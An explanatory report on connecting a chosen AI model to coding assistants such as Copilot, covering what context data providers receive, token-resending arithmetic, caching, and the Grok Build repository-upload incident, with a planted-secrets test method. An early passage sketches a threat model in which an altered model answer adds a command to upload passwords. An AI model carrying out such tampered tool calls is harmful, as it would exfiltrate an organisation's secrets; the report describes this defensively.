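# Connecting an AI model of your own choice: what data it receives and what can go wrong

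## How an organisation connects a model of its own choice

Many software products with a built-in AI model now let the customer replace it with another, an arrangement usually called *bring your own key*. The customer opens an account with a company that runs AI models and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account to that company's servers. The customer enters the key in the product, which then sends its requests to those servers. The product is the *host system*, and the model the customer picks is the *chosen model*. A model can work only on what it receives, so replacing the model also means sending the customer's documents, code and messages to a new recipient.

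### One request, out and back

A software company whose programmers use GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant of Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, in Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) might want to use a model from the French firm Mistral instead of a built-in one. *Use your own language model key in VS Code* (Cinnamon, 2026) gives a configuration for this case that is fewer than twenty lines long. It contains an address on Mistral's servers, the company's key, the name of the model and a few facts about what the model can handle, such as a maximum input of 256,000 tokens. A *token* is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, so the limit is roughly 190,000 words. Once the configuration is in place, the Mistral model appears in the same menu as the built-in ones.

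A programmer types that the login test is failing and asks for a fix. VS Code is the *client*, the software on the company's side that assembles requests and acts on the answers. According to Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a request includes standing instructions, the programmer's message, the structure of the project, the earlier conversation, the results of earlier steps and any notes saved from previous sessions. Together these form the *context*, everything the model can read in one request. The client adds a list of tools the model may request, such as reading a file or running a terminal command, and sends everything to the address in the configuration.

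The *provider*, the company that runs the model, receives the requests at that address. (Some organisations put a *router* in between, a service that passes requests on to one of several providers.) The provider's servers run the model on the context and send back its answer. A language model produces only text, so if it needs the output of the failing test, its answer contains a *tool call*, a written request for the client to carry out an action. In Kasper's example, the tool call names the terminal tool and gives the command that runs the project's tests. VS Code checks the arguments, asks the programmer to confirm if the tool requires it, runs the command on the programmer's machine and adds the output to the context. Then it sends the enlarged context to Mistral again.

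The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, and the programmer sees that answer as the reply. A model run with tools in such a loop is called an *agent*. OpenAI's rival assistant Codex works the same way. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before replying to a single message.

Two different harms are possible on this path. Someone who should not see the data, such as an employee of the provider or an intruder on its servers, might read it. Someone might also alter the provider's answer. That answer turns into commands on the programmer's machine, so anyone who can change the answer can change the commands. For example, a command to run tests might arrive with an added instruction to upload the company's passwords. The alteration can happen on the way back, at the provider, or much earlier, during the model's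 training. It can also lead to the first harm, since an altered tool call can fetch files that the client would never have put into the context.

### Who trained the model and who runs it

In the example, Mistral both trained the model and runs it. The company that trained a model is its *developer*. The developer and the provider are often different companies. Anthropic develops the Claude models, but when a Copilot user picks Claude from GitHub's built-in menu, the request may go to Amazon, Google or Anthropic, according to GitHub's page on model hosting.

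The company that develops a model and the company that runs it are most clearly separated with an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In mid-2026, the models GitHub offered included Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. GitHub and Microsoft run it themselves on Microsoft's Azure cloud in the United States, and GitHub states that customers' prompts and the model's responses do not go to Moonshot. The effects of Moonshot's training remain, however. GitHub warns that the model "may be less aligned than other Copilot models" and tells customers to run their own evaluations before they switch it on.

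A company uneasy about a "Chinese model" therefore needs to consider the provider and the developer separately. Who can read the company's data depends on the provider, while any behaviour trained into the model came from the developer. If the company used the same Kimi model through Moonshot's own service, Moonshot would be both provider and developer.

### The ways of connecting

The simplest way is to use the customer's own key with a provider, as in the Mistral case. Copilot supports this in two ways. A user can enter a key in the client, which then sends requests straight to the provider. Or an administrator can enter the key in GitHub's enterprise settings, and then every request passes through GitHub's servers on its way to the provider, so one more company handles it. GitHub recommends the administrator's version to most organisations because users never handle the key and GitHub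 can report all usage. It suggests keys entered by users for local models, isolated networks and experiments with new providers.

A second way to connect a model is through a router, also called a gateway or proxy. OpenRouter is a commercial router that gives access to many models through one account, and an organisation can also run its own. Triton AI's *Claude Code* describes the setup at the University of California, San Diego, where users of Claude Code (Anthropic's counterpart to Copilot) enter the address of the university's gateway and a key from the university. Cloudflare sells a gateway that can store the customer's provider key or accept it with each request. A router handles both the request and the answer, so a dishonest one could do both kinds of harm.

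The third way is to reach a model through the organisation's existing cloud account, using Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's Vertex AI. GitHub (2026) advertised this option to regulated businesses in June, when it added support for customers' own keys to the Copilot desktop app. These businesses could send requests through their own cloud account and keep their existing regions and data-handling terms. If the cloud supplier already stores the organisation's files, changing models may not send data to any new recipient.

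Finally, the organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Free programs such as Ollama and vLLM make the model available at a local address, and the client sends its requests there as it would to any provider. This can require powerful hardware. According to the VS Code documentation, Microsoft's MAI Code 1.1 Flash, which Copilot users can download and run on their own computer, needs a graphics processor with at least 96 gigabytes of memory. The same page warns that local models may lack the safety filters of the cloud models and may be more susceptible to malicious instructions.

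A "local" or "offline" setting may not keep data on the user's machine. Copilot's command-line client has an offline mode that cuts off contact with GitHub, but GitHub warns in its instructions that the client still sends prompts and code to the configured address if that address belongs to a remote provider. If the configuration is wrong, the client never silently falls back to GitHub's own models, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026). By contrast, if a user has allowed VS Code's automatic mode to choose the downloaded Microsoft model, it can still send a request to a cloud model when the local one fails to respond.

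### Whose terms and whose filters apply in Copilot

GitHub introduced the feature in stages, starting with VS Code in March 2025, according to *Expanding Model Choice in VS Code with Bring Your Own Key* (Guzzardo McVicker and Boggan, 2025). On 20 November 2025 it opened a preview for enterprises, with Anthropic, Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI and xAI as the first suppliers. In January 2026 it added Amazon Bedrock, Google AI Studio and, more importantly, any provider whose servers accept requests in OpenAI's format (GitHub, 2026). Users on business plans could enter their own keys in VS Code from 22 April 2026 (GitHub, *Bring your own language model key in VS Code now available*). On 17 June GitHub made the models that administrators had connected available on the command line (GitHub, *Copilot CLI supports enterprise bring your own key (BYOK) models*). The enterprise version was still a preview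 in November 2026.

GitHub's setup guide gives four reasons for an enterprise to use its own keys. The enterprise can choose providers that meet its policies and regulatory requirements, use its existing contracts and credits, monitor usage through the provider's dashboards, and connect specialised models it has built. Whether its data are safer depends on which provider it chooses.

The provider's terms govern the data. GitHub's *Application card* and VS Code's *Understand language models* both state that prompts and responses go to the selected provider and may fall under its retention and privacy policies. GitHub has negotiated commitments with several providers of its built-in models, including promises not to train on customers' data. Those commitments may not cover a customer that uses its own key, so it would need to check its own contract. Other vendors have similar arrangements.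 Under Posit's *Privacy & terms*, for example, customers of the data-science editor Positron make their own agreement with a provider and pay it directly.

GitHub's documents do not quite agree on filters. According to the GitHub card, responses pass through GitHub's servers whichever provider is active, and "may have content filtering" before the user sees them. That cannot be true when a user enters their own key, because the client then talks to the provider directly. Patel and Khandale (2025), in *Bring Your Own Model to Chat in Visual Studio*, state more bluntly that output in Visual Studio, Microsoft's other code editor, comes directly from the provider and may bypass Copilot's filters. The card most likely describes only the administrator's version, and even there it does not guarantee filtering. The filters would also do little to prevent the second harm, because GitHub describes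 them as checks for harmful or offensive content and for copies of public code, and a tampered terminal command is neither.

The chosen model also replaces only some of Copilot's models. Even with a customer's own key, some actions in agent mode, such as applying code changes, may still use Copilot's built-in models. VS Code also uses small models in the background to write chat titles and descriptions of code changes, and these are GitHub's by default when the user is signed in to Copilot. Settings in VS Code can move these background tasks to the chosen model, but code completion and semantic search stay with GitHub. A company that connects Mistral and leaves the other settings alone is therefore probably sending data to both Mistral and GitHub.

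Administrators may not know that users have swapped the model. GitHub announced in April that the policy allowing users' own keys in VS Code was on by default, but the VS Code documentation is inconsistent about whether an administrator can switch the policy off or must first switch it on. An organisation that cares about this should check the actual setting. VS Code and the command-line client also accept a user's own key without a GitHub login, so a policy tied to a GitHub account probably would not apply to someone who has not signed in.

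### A change of address

All of this is easy because model services now accept nearly the same request, a list of messages and a list of tools, and return text and tool calls. The custom connection in VS Code supports three formats, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and works with any server that accepts one of them. For a model on the user's own machine, the command-line client needs only an address and a model name. Google's *OpenAI compatibility* explains that programmers can switch software written for OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini by changing three lines, which hold the key, the address and the model name. The IETF Internet-Draft *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), which is only a proposal, describes one of OpenAI's formats as a de facto standard.

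The host system's maker does not have to take part. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Claude Code* shows users how to connect Anthropic's assistant to the servers of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also runs its own models. The user changes the address and the key and sets some model names. If the assistant still requests a model whose name begins with "claude-opus", DeepSeek's servers use DeepSeek's V4 Pro instead, so the model name in a request does not prove which model answered.

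A shared format guarantees only that the two sides can exchange messages. Microsoft does much more before it releases a built-in model. Kasper describes separate instructions for each model, different editing tools for Claude and GPT models, and a custom test suite that runs whole tasks inside the editor. These tests mainly measure whether the model does the job well and at what cost, so they are not a security audit. A model at an address the customer entered may not have gone through even these tests.

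GitHub is more selective about the models it supplies. Under its *Global model policy generally available* (2026), newly released models can switch on automatically for business customers, except for open-weight models and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, which stay off until an administrator enables them. No comparable check is possible for "any compatible provider". The server at the address might belong to a large cloud company, a service that forwards requests to firms unknown to the customer, or someone who set it up last week, and the answers would arrive in the same format. Guzzardo McVicker and Boggan explain that even managing a growing list of approved providers was a challenge for users and for Microsoft's team, and that Microsoft responded by letting providers add their own models to VS Code through extensions.

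In the card, GitHub makes the customer responsible for keeping the key secure, validating the output and judging whether the chosen model meets its safety requirements.

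## Why the chosen model has to be sent so much data

Developers train general models on material they collect, most of it public. The Mistral model in the example can write competent Python, but it has no information about the company's login code, the failing test, or the decision last spring that explains why the two fit together so oddly. The company can supply this information only through the context.

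An organisation can build some of its knowledge into the model's parameters by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on the organisation's own examples. The examples must still go to whoever does the training, and if the organisation's code changes every day, the fine-tuned model will soon be out of date.

Model services typically keep no memory between requests, so Claude Code resends the whole context with every new message, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains. That context includes any notes saved from earlier sessions.

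The client cannot easily pick out the right files beforehand, because finding them is part of the job. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, split the work of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 real programming problems into stages. Searching the code and inspecting files took up 30% of the rounds. Whatever the model reads in that stage stays in the conversation, and the client sends it again with every later request.

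### What fills the context

In *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, the blogger 0xkato measured how much a request contains before any work has begun. Codex lets users set the address of their own provider, so 0xkato entered the address of a program on the same machine that recorded the requests. The 16-character prompt "Reply with pong." produced a request of 42,980 bytes, or roughly 9,435 tokens. About 25 of those tokens were the prompt and its wrapping, while more than 7,600 were Codex's main instructions and tool descriptions, which come from OpenAI and reveal almost nothing about the customer.

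Over a long session, the data sent to the model shifts from mostly the vendor's boilerplate to mostly material from the customer's own work. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed a day of traffic from three deployed applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent. In one session they followed step by step, instructions and tool descriptions made up 99.7% of the first request. By the end, 84.3% of the context was history, mostly tool calls and their results. At step 261 the model had to process 166,721 tokens to write 151.

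### The arithmetic of sending everything again

Suppose a conversation has *F* fixed tokens, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and each turn adds *d* tokens, such as a message, an answer or the output of a tool. Request number *k* then holds *F* + *kd* tokens. Over *n* turns, the client sends the fixed tokens *n* times. It also sends *d* added tokens in the first request, 2*d* in the second and so on up to *nd*, which sum to *dn*(*n* + 1)/2. The total is therefore *nF* + *dn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. The distinct content is only *F* + *nd* tokens, the size of the last request.

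With *F* = 20,000, *d* = 2,000 and *n* = 50, the numbers grow like this:

| Request | Tokens in this request | Tokens sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 310,000 |
| 25 | 70,000 | 1,150,000 |
| 50 | 120,000 | 3,550,000 |

The client sends 3.55 million tokens, but only 120,000 of them are distinct. In a 100-turn conversation, the total rises to 12.1 million, of which 220,000 are distinct. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends also grows quadratically.

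A small recorded test fits the formula well. 0xkato had Codex repair a bug in a scripted session of ten requests, which grew from 9,815 tokens to 11,889. The requests totaled about 109,000 tokens, of which fewer than 12,000 were not repeats of text already sent. They grew more slowly than in a real session because a fixed script replaced the model's answers.

The Mistral model from the example accepts at most 256,000 tokens, and with the figures in the table, a conversation would reach that limit at request 118. Clients usually *compact* the conversation before then by asking the model for a summary and continuing from that. But the request for a summary has to contain the history. In the traffic that Chang and colleagues analysed, a compaction took 176,000 input tokens on average. Later requests are shorter, but by then the provider has received the full text.

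Which figure matters depends on the risk. A provider that reads every request sees 120,000 tokens of distinct content and learns nothing new from the repeats. An intruder who obtains a single request, say from a log file, may learn almost as much, because the average request in the example holds 71,000 tokens, more than half of the distinct content, and the last one holds all of it.

The total of 3.55 million tokens mainly affects the bill and the computing load, but it also reflects how many copies of the data exist. If a tool result in request 10 contains a password, it appears in 41 requests, and deleting the file it came from at turn 20 does not remove it from the conversation. The risk that someone alters an answer depends on the number of answers and hardly at all on the number of tokens, since each of the fifty answers could carry a harmful command.

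### One engineer's ten weeks

Providers avoid much of the repeated work through *prompt caching*. For each token, a model computes intermediate numbers that it uses in later steps of the calculation. The provider keeps these numbers for a while and reuses them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Billing records therefore list separately the tokens read from the cache, the tokens processed and stored there, and the tokens processed without being stored.

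*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) used such records to reconstruct one engineer's use of Claude Code from 9 June to 18 August 2026. The engineer worked on six projects in 42 sessions, and the client made 3,723 calls to the model. The servers read 940 million tokens from the cache, wrote 48 million to it, and received 168,000 tokens of input outside it. The models produced 3.6 million tokens, so the servers read about 260 tokens from the cache for each one produced.

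In a typical call, 804 tokens were new and 153,355 came from the cache, so the whole request was about as long as a sizeable novel and the new part was about a page. In sessions of at least twenty turns, the cached context per turn grew 5.3-fold, from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of the session to 372,000 in the last. (Long sessions weigh more heavily in that average. If every session counts equally, the growth is 3.8-fold.) Within a single task the context grew only 1.4-fold, so most of what the model received at the start of a task was left over from earlier tasks.

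The engineer's habit of continuing the same session across tasks caused some of this resending. Vartziotis and colleagues calculated that the servers would have read 76% fewer cached tokens if the engineer had opened a new session for each task. They treat this as an upper limit, because a new session would have to look up some of the earlier information again. Most of the saving would have been in repeated data, so the provider would still have received nearly all the same files over the ten weeks, though a single request would have exposed much less.

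The 48 million written tokens probably contain much less distinct content than that number suggests. Cached entries expire, after five minutes by default according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, and the server then has to process and store the same text again. In the coding sessions of Chang and colleagues, where entries also lasted five minutes, rewriting after such expiries accounted for 55.9% of all tokens written to the cache. If the engineer's sessions had the same share, about 21 million tokens would remain, and some of those would be the models' own answers sent back as input. This is a rough guess, since the two sets of users may take very different breaks.

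The figure of 48 million also excludes most of the work that Claude Code delegated. For some subtasks, Claude Code starts a second assistant with its own context, and the main session log recorded only that assistant's final call. For 106 such delegations, the main log recorded 6.0 million tokens, while the assistants' own records contained 59.8 million. An organisation that audits its data flow from the main log alone would miss nine tenths of the delegated tokens.

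This data all comes from one person using one client, and the researchers selected project folders with more than about a million tokens, so it excludes light use. They expect re-read context to dominate for other Claude Code users too, because the client works the same way for everyone, but the totals are specific to this engineer. They withheld the transcripts because these contain proprietary code, which the provider had already received during normal use.

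### Agents and single questions

Bai and colleagues ran agents using eight models released in 2025 on the 500 programming problems, four times each, and compared their token counts with those of two simpler uses of a model. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical question about code that a model answers in one go, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Input accounted for most of the difference.

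These ratios show that an organisation cannot estimate a coding agent's data flow from its experience with a chatbot. They do not measure how many tokens an agent wastes, because they compare different jobs. A short puzzle about one function would need few tokens even if an agent solved it, while repairing a fault in a large project requires a lot of reading by any method.

Older figures from OpenRouter, the commercial router, support this. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average OpenRouter request grew roughly fourfold, from about 1,500 input tokens to more than 6,000 by late 2025. Programming requests drove the increase, routinely exceeding 20,000 tokens, while other categories stayed short and hardly grew. The typical call in the engineer's trace from the following summer was about 25 times as long as OpenRouter's average, but that compares one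 heavy user of an agent with everyone on the service.

### What a swap adds

Suppose the programmer has worked with the Mistral model for fifty turns and then switches to a different provider's model without starting a new conversation. The new model has no record of the earlier work, so the client has to send it the history. In the example, the new provider receives about 120,000 tokens with its first request, even if the programmer types only "continue".

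The second provider needs this transfer even if the first has cached the conversation. The intermediate numbers in a cache depend on the parameters of the model that computed them, so no other model can use them. This is true even of models from the same company. According to Anthropic, each Claude model has its own cache, and after a switch the new model has to read the whole conversation on the next request without using the old cache. The numbers would also be awkward to transfer because they take up so much space. Chang and colleagues measured up to 11 gigabytes of them for a single Claude Code session running on a large DeepSeek model.

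A model's reasoning may also be lost when a user switches models. Anthropic returns its models' reasoning steps as encrypted blocks, which the client sends back with each later message. Models older than Claude Fable 5.1 cannot read the blocks that Fable 5.1 produces, and Anthropic's servers drop them. Another company's model could not decrypt them. Codex has a similar feature for compaction. On OpenAI's own service, the compacted history includes an encrypted item that replaces the earlier conversation, so a customer who then switches providers would probably have to resend the original text. 0xkato found that with a custom provider, Codex instead requests a readable summary from that provider's model. In the test, this took one request of about 21,400 tokens and shrank the conversation to 9,500.

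The fixed part of each request, *F* in the formula, can also grow. Claude Code normally leaves out the full descriptions of tools from connected services until the model needs them. If the user has entered the address of a gateway, it may instead load them all at the start and send them with every request. The descriptions are rarely secret, but they can show which internal systems an organisation has connected.

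Many products find relevant documents with an *embedding model*, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Every document has to be sent to the embedding model once to build an index of these lists, but each later search sends only the question. In a research application that Chang and colleagues tested, a document-indexing request contained 325 times as much text as a search request. Lists from different embedding models are not comparable, so an organisation that replaces its embedding model has to send the whole collection again. It can keep the index if it replaces only the model that writes the answers, as in Copilot, where GitHub continues to handle semantic search. Fine-tuning changes only the model being trained, so getting the same specialisation in another model requires training that model too. If a different provider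 does the training, that provider also receives the examples.

A session can also switch models without anyone choosing it. With some Claude models, if a safety filter flags a request, Claude Code reruns it on another Claude model and continues the session there. The data may then stay with the same provider. But if an organisation has set up a second provider as a fallback for outages, the first request after a failure carries the entire history to that provider. A brief outage late in a long session could disclose nearly as much to the second provider as a permanent move would.

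Trials increase the number of recipients more obviously. A company that tests three providers on the same fifty-turn job sends the material to all three. Each model selects which files to open, so together the three may receive more than the 120,000 distinct tokens of a single run. Such trials are probably common. Aubakirova and colleagues found that new open-weight models gained a substantial share of OpenRouter's traffic within weeks of release, which they attribute to users eager to experiment.

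The new model may also need more turns for the same work. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The ranking was much the same on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so the difference did not come from some models attempting harder problems. Part of it came from repetition, because in several of the models that used more tokens, about half of all file operations returned to a file the model had already opened or changed. An extra million tokens may therefore reveal few additional files.

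In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly the setup this report covers. They ran Claude Code with open-weight models from Google and Alibaba in place of Claude, sending the requests through their own gateway. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Google's Gemma took 18 turns on average when it reasoned before acting and 109 when it did not. One task took 786 turns. Without reasoning, Gemma tried to edit files 2,757 times on these tasks and failed 95% of the time, often repeating the same mistake. The average context grew much less than the number of turns, from 37,000 to 60,000 tokens. A badly matched model can therefore multiply the traffic and the number of answers someone could tamper with, while only moderately increasing the amount of data disclosed.

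### How much of this a choice of model requires

The large volumes of data come from open-ended work, in which the model has to explore, act and look at the results. An agent with a built-in model needs the same kinds of context, so choosing your own model mainly changes who receives it.

Narrow tasks need very little data. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* includes an example in which the whole request, a multiple-choice question to a Claude model, is 60 tokens long. A company that wants its support emails sorted into categories can send one email and a list of categories at a time. Chang and colleagues found that a fixed procedure, which retrieves a few passages and asks one question about them, used far fewer tokens per session than agents that work in a loop. Even a 60-token request can contain sensitive data, such as a diagnosis or a password.

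Agents may also keep more context than they need. In 99% of the 3,170 compactions that Chang and colleagues observed, the context shrank by more than 70%. A much shorter text could therefore replace the history later on, but the model may still have needed the original when it first read it, since an agent looking for a fault has to open files that turn out to be irrelevant.

Caching saves computation and money, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data disclosed. The server can reuse earlier computation only if the client sends the same text again, and if anything near the beginning changes, the server must recompute everything after it. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the servers reused between 84.6% and 99.5% of the input, but the provider still received all of it.

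Some newer services reduce the amount of data sent over the network. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* keeps a connection open and holds the recent conversation in the server's memory, so the client sends only what is new. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* works the same way. Anthropic introduced a similar option, message threads, in a test version on 2 November 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026). In the fifty-turn example, any of these would cut the tokens sent from 3.55 million to about 120,000. An eavesdropper who captured a single late request would also get far less data.

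The provider learns as much as before, because its model still processes the entire conversation. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input even when the client does not resend them. If the server loses its copy and has stored nothing on disk, the client must send the full context again.

Sending everything each time has one advantage for confidentiality, because the provider can continue the conversation without keeping a copy of it. Bolin gives this as a main reason why Codex, as of January 2026, sent the full history even though OpenAI's service could already refer back to stored answers. Some customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider promises not to store requests and answers after replying. Stored answers would have conflicted with that agreement. OpenAI's newer mode avoids the conflict by keeping the conversation only in memory, so the customer then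 depends on the provider to discard it.

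## What the client software sends beyond what the model needs

The requests described so far go to the provider because the model has to read them. The client can also send data that no model reads, usually to the company that makes the client. This data can include usage statistics, error reports, an index for searching the code, and copies of files or whole conversations. Users easily confuse the two flows because the same program sends both. When an organisation changes providers, its model requests go to the new one, but the other uploads may continue.

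### Grok Build in July 2026

Grok Build is a coding assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* (2026), xAI had marketed it with the claim "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". On 12 July 2026 a researcher using the name cereblab published recordings that contradicted this. (In July, Grok Build was a program for the terminal. SpaceX has since given the same name to Cursor, a code editor it had bought, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November.)

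cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. The client encrypts its traffic, so cereblab routed it through an intercepting proxy, a program that decrypts each request, records it and passes it on. This works only if the client accepts the proxy's certificate, and Grok Build did. cereblab also planted false secrets in a test project, each containing a unique string. One was a fake database password in a ".env" file, where programmers often keep real ones. If such a string turned up in the recordings, it had to come from the planted file.

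When Grok Build read the ".env" file, it sent the fake password unaltered in its request to the model. That is normal for a cloud assistant, although a filter could have removed the password. But the client also separately uploaded an archive of the session, including the password, to xAI's storage.

cereblab then tried a 12 GB repository (a project folder with its history of changes) full of random files that the assistant never read. The model traffic for the session came to 192 KB in five requests. Meanwhile the client sent 5.1 GiB, or about 5.5 billion bytes, to storage, roughly 27,800 times as much. It was still uploading when cereblab stopped recording. xAI's servers kept accepting the files even after the free account had run out of model usage and the model had stopped answering.

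To find out which files the client was sending, cereblab planted a marker in a file in a real project and gave the prompt "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." The client uploaded a 152 KB bundle in the format of Git, the program most programmers use to track changes. Cereblab rebuilt the project from the recorded bundle, including the file with the marker and the full history of earlier versions, which can still contain a password that a programmer deleted months ago. A second project gave the same result.

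The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the upload went through a channel separate from the model's, so the upload does not mean that the model disobeyed. In a control run with a similar prompt, the unread file's marker never appeared in the model traffic. An instruction to the model has no effect on parts of the client that the model does not control.

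The ratio of 27,800 is also specific to one test. The upload grew with the repository's size, and the 152 KB bundle was smaller than the model traffic in the 12 GB session. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) says the coding task required 192 KB, but cereblab did not record that session's prompt, so the figure measures only what went to the model.

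The recordings prove that the client sent the files and that xAI's servers accepted them, but not that xAI trained on the code or that anyone read it. cereblab did not test whether the client uploaded files that Git is set to ignore.

In a comment under cereblab's write-up, a user called wetlink reported finding 339 queued uploads in the logs of the same version on a second Mac. One session covered the user's entire home directory. The logs are weaker evidence than the recordings because a queued upload may never have arrived, but they make a fault on cereblab's machine an unlikely explanation.

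### What xAI changed

The uploads stopped on 13 July. The Hacker News reports that cereblab retested the same version six times and saw none. xAI's server was now sending the program a setting that disabled them. A separate analysis of version 0.2.99 found the upload code still in place, so xAI could have turned uploads back on without updating the program.

Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded and said that keeping some data helps with debugging. In *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely objects that debugging does not require password files or a project's history. But the logs that wetlink found list copies of the code from before and after each turn, which could help an engineer replay a failed session, so debugging is a plausible motive. The copies would also be useful for training, and the recordings don't show which purpose xAI had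 in mind.

xAI published the program's source code on 15 July. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returns an error. In its accompanying statement, which Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* quotes, the company admitted that it had retained data by default for users without a zero data retention agreement. It also claimed that all users had always been able to disable the upload. That may be technically true, since wetlink found a line for the configuration file that blocked it. But cereblab found no description of the upload in the installation and quick-start material, so few users would have known to look for such a line.

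CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* notes that xAI had not disclosed how many users the uploads affected, how long it had stored the data or whether it would notify anyone. According to TNW, no independent audit had confirmed the deletion.

### Why the training setting did not stop the upload

Grok Build had a setting called "Improve the model". cereblab switched it off before the test with the off-limits file, and the client uploaded the whole repository anyway. The setting concerns training, which is something a company does with data it already has. Several controls existed, and they governed different things:

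| Control | What it governs | Effect on the repository upload |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" setting | Whether xAI may train on the data | None |
| "/privacy" command | Whether xAI keeps the data | None, according to cereblab's later test |
| Line in the user's configuration file | Whether the client sends the repository | Blocked it in wetlink's test |
| Setting sent by xAI's server | Whether the client sends the repository | No uploads in six retests |

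A company can keep a promise not to train on code and still store that code for years. Zero data retention is also a promise about how the company treats data it has already received. Only the last two controls kept the repository on the user's machine, and xAI could reverse the server's setting at any time.

### What other coding tools send

In cereblab's own comparison, which The Hacker News summarises, Claude Code and Codex sent no copy of the repository. Google's Gemini CLI sent none when idle, but the account reached its usage limit before the test with a realistic task could finish.

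The Stochastic Parrot, a publication that AI models write and run, repeated the no-read test in October 2026. It ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI three times each and found neither planted strings nor Git bundles in the traffic. The only large upload outside the model traffic was about 400 KB of usage metrics from Codex, with no file contents. These results make an automatic upload like Grok Build's unlikely under default settings, but nine runs with one prompt on one machine are little evidence of what the clients send during real work.

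According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code by default sends Anthropic usage metrics, which exclude code and file paths, and sends error reports to an outside service called Sentry. If a user submits feedback with a command, the client uploads the full conversation, including code. After a session, it may also ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, the client removes keys that match known patterns and uploads the transcript with its source code unchanged.

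OpenAI turns on usage analytics by default in Codex's VS Code extension, but users can opt out, according to a note on a code change, *feat(app-server): add an --analytics-default-enabled flag* (Lin, 2026).

Cursor receives much more. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that if a user turns on indexing, the client uploads the codebase in small chunks. Cursor's servers compute embeddings, the lists of numbers used for search, and then discard the text, though they may keep the embeddings and file names. This contradicts Gergely, who praises Cursor for creating the embeddings on the user's machine. Cursor also temporarily caches encrypted file contents on its servers. If Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store code and prompts and train on them.

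Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* compares the documents of five tools as of 15 July 2026. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, concluded that only Cursor and Grok Build sent more code than the task needed, and that Cursor disclosed it. By Arize's reading, Copilot sends little beyond the task, but GitHub had been training on individual Copilot users' prompts and code snippets since April unless they opted out. Business customers were exempt by contract.

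### A scorecard based on documents

*Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) scored five assistants on 14 criteria, using legal terms, enterprise agreements, technical documentation and outside audits from mid-2025. Each assistant earned 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. A legal expert and a data protection officer set the weights of the three categories: 42.5% for technical safeguards, 32.5% for data governance and 25% for transparency and user control. The total score is the weighted sum of the category scores, scaled to 100.

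Google Gemini came first with 89.25, followed by Claude with 81.88, GitHub Copilot with 78.75, Amazon Q Developer with 72.38 and OpenAI's GPT models with 68. At the time, all except Claude were trained on consumers' data unless those consumers opted out. Four of the five left it to users to keep passwords and other secrets out of their prompts.

The ranking is not precise enough to justify its decimals. If the four transparency criteria count equally, a one-point change on any of them changes the total by 3.125 points, which is the whole gap between Claude and Copilot. The 21-point gap between first and last is more meaningful.

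None of the 14 criteria measures how much data a client sends, and AL-Maamari acknowledges that the study did not test the software. A company with excellent documents could have scored well even if its client uploaded whole repositories.

### Testing a client with planted secrets

An organisation can repeat cereblab's test on the client it uses. It needs a spare machine, a project with no real secrets in it and an intercepting proxy. It should plant a different random string in each kind of place that matters:

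- a file the task needs and one it does not
- a file Git is set to ignore
- a file deleted from the project but still in its history
- a file outside the project folder

It helps to make some of the strings look like real keys. The strings in cereblab's test did not look like real keys, so the test could not show whether Grok Build had a filter for recognisable key formats.

In the first run, the tester should ask the assistant to read one of the planted files. If the string planted in that file does not appear in the recording, the proxy is missing traffic, and a search that finds nothing would not show that nothing was sent. The tester then gives the assistant a prompt that requires no files, followed by a realistic task. Finally, the tester searches everything the client sent to any address and totals the bytes sent to each one.

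A plain text search can miss a lot because compression hides the strings. cereblab had to unpack the session archive and rebuild the project from the Git bundle to find the markers. Byte counts are a useful second check, since sending five gigabytes to a storage address is suspicious even if nobody can read the data.

cereblab's first attempt shows how else such a test can fail. It measured the network traffic of a single process, found less than 1 MB, and concluded that the large uploads had failed. In fact a separate process handled them, and some went directly to Google's servers. cereblab retracted the claim after recording the traffic itself. wetlink made a different mistake and reported that Grok Build ignored two of its privacy settings, when other settings left over on the test machine had overridden them.

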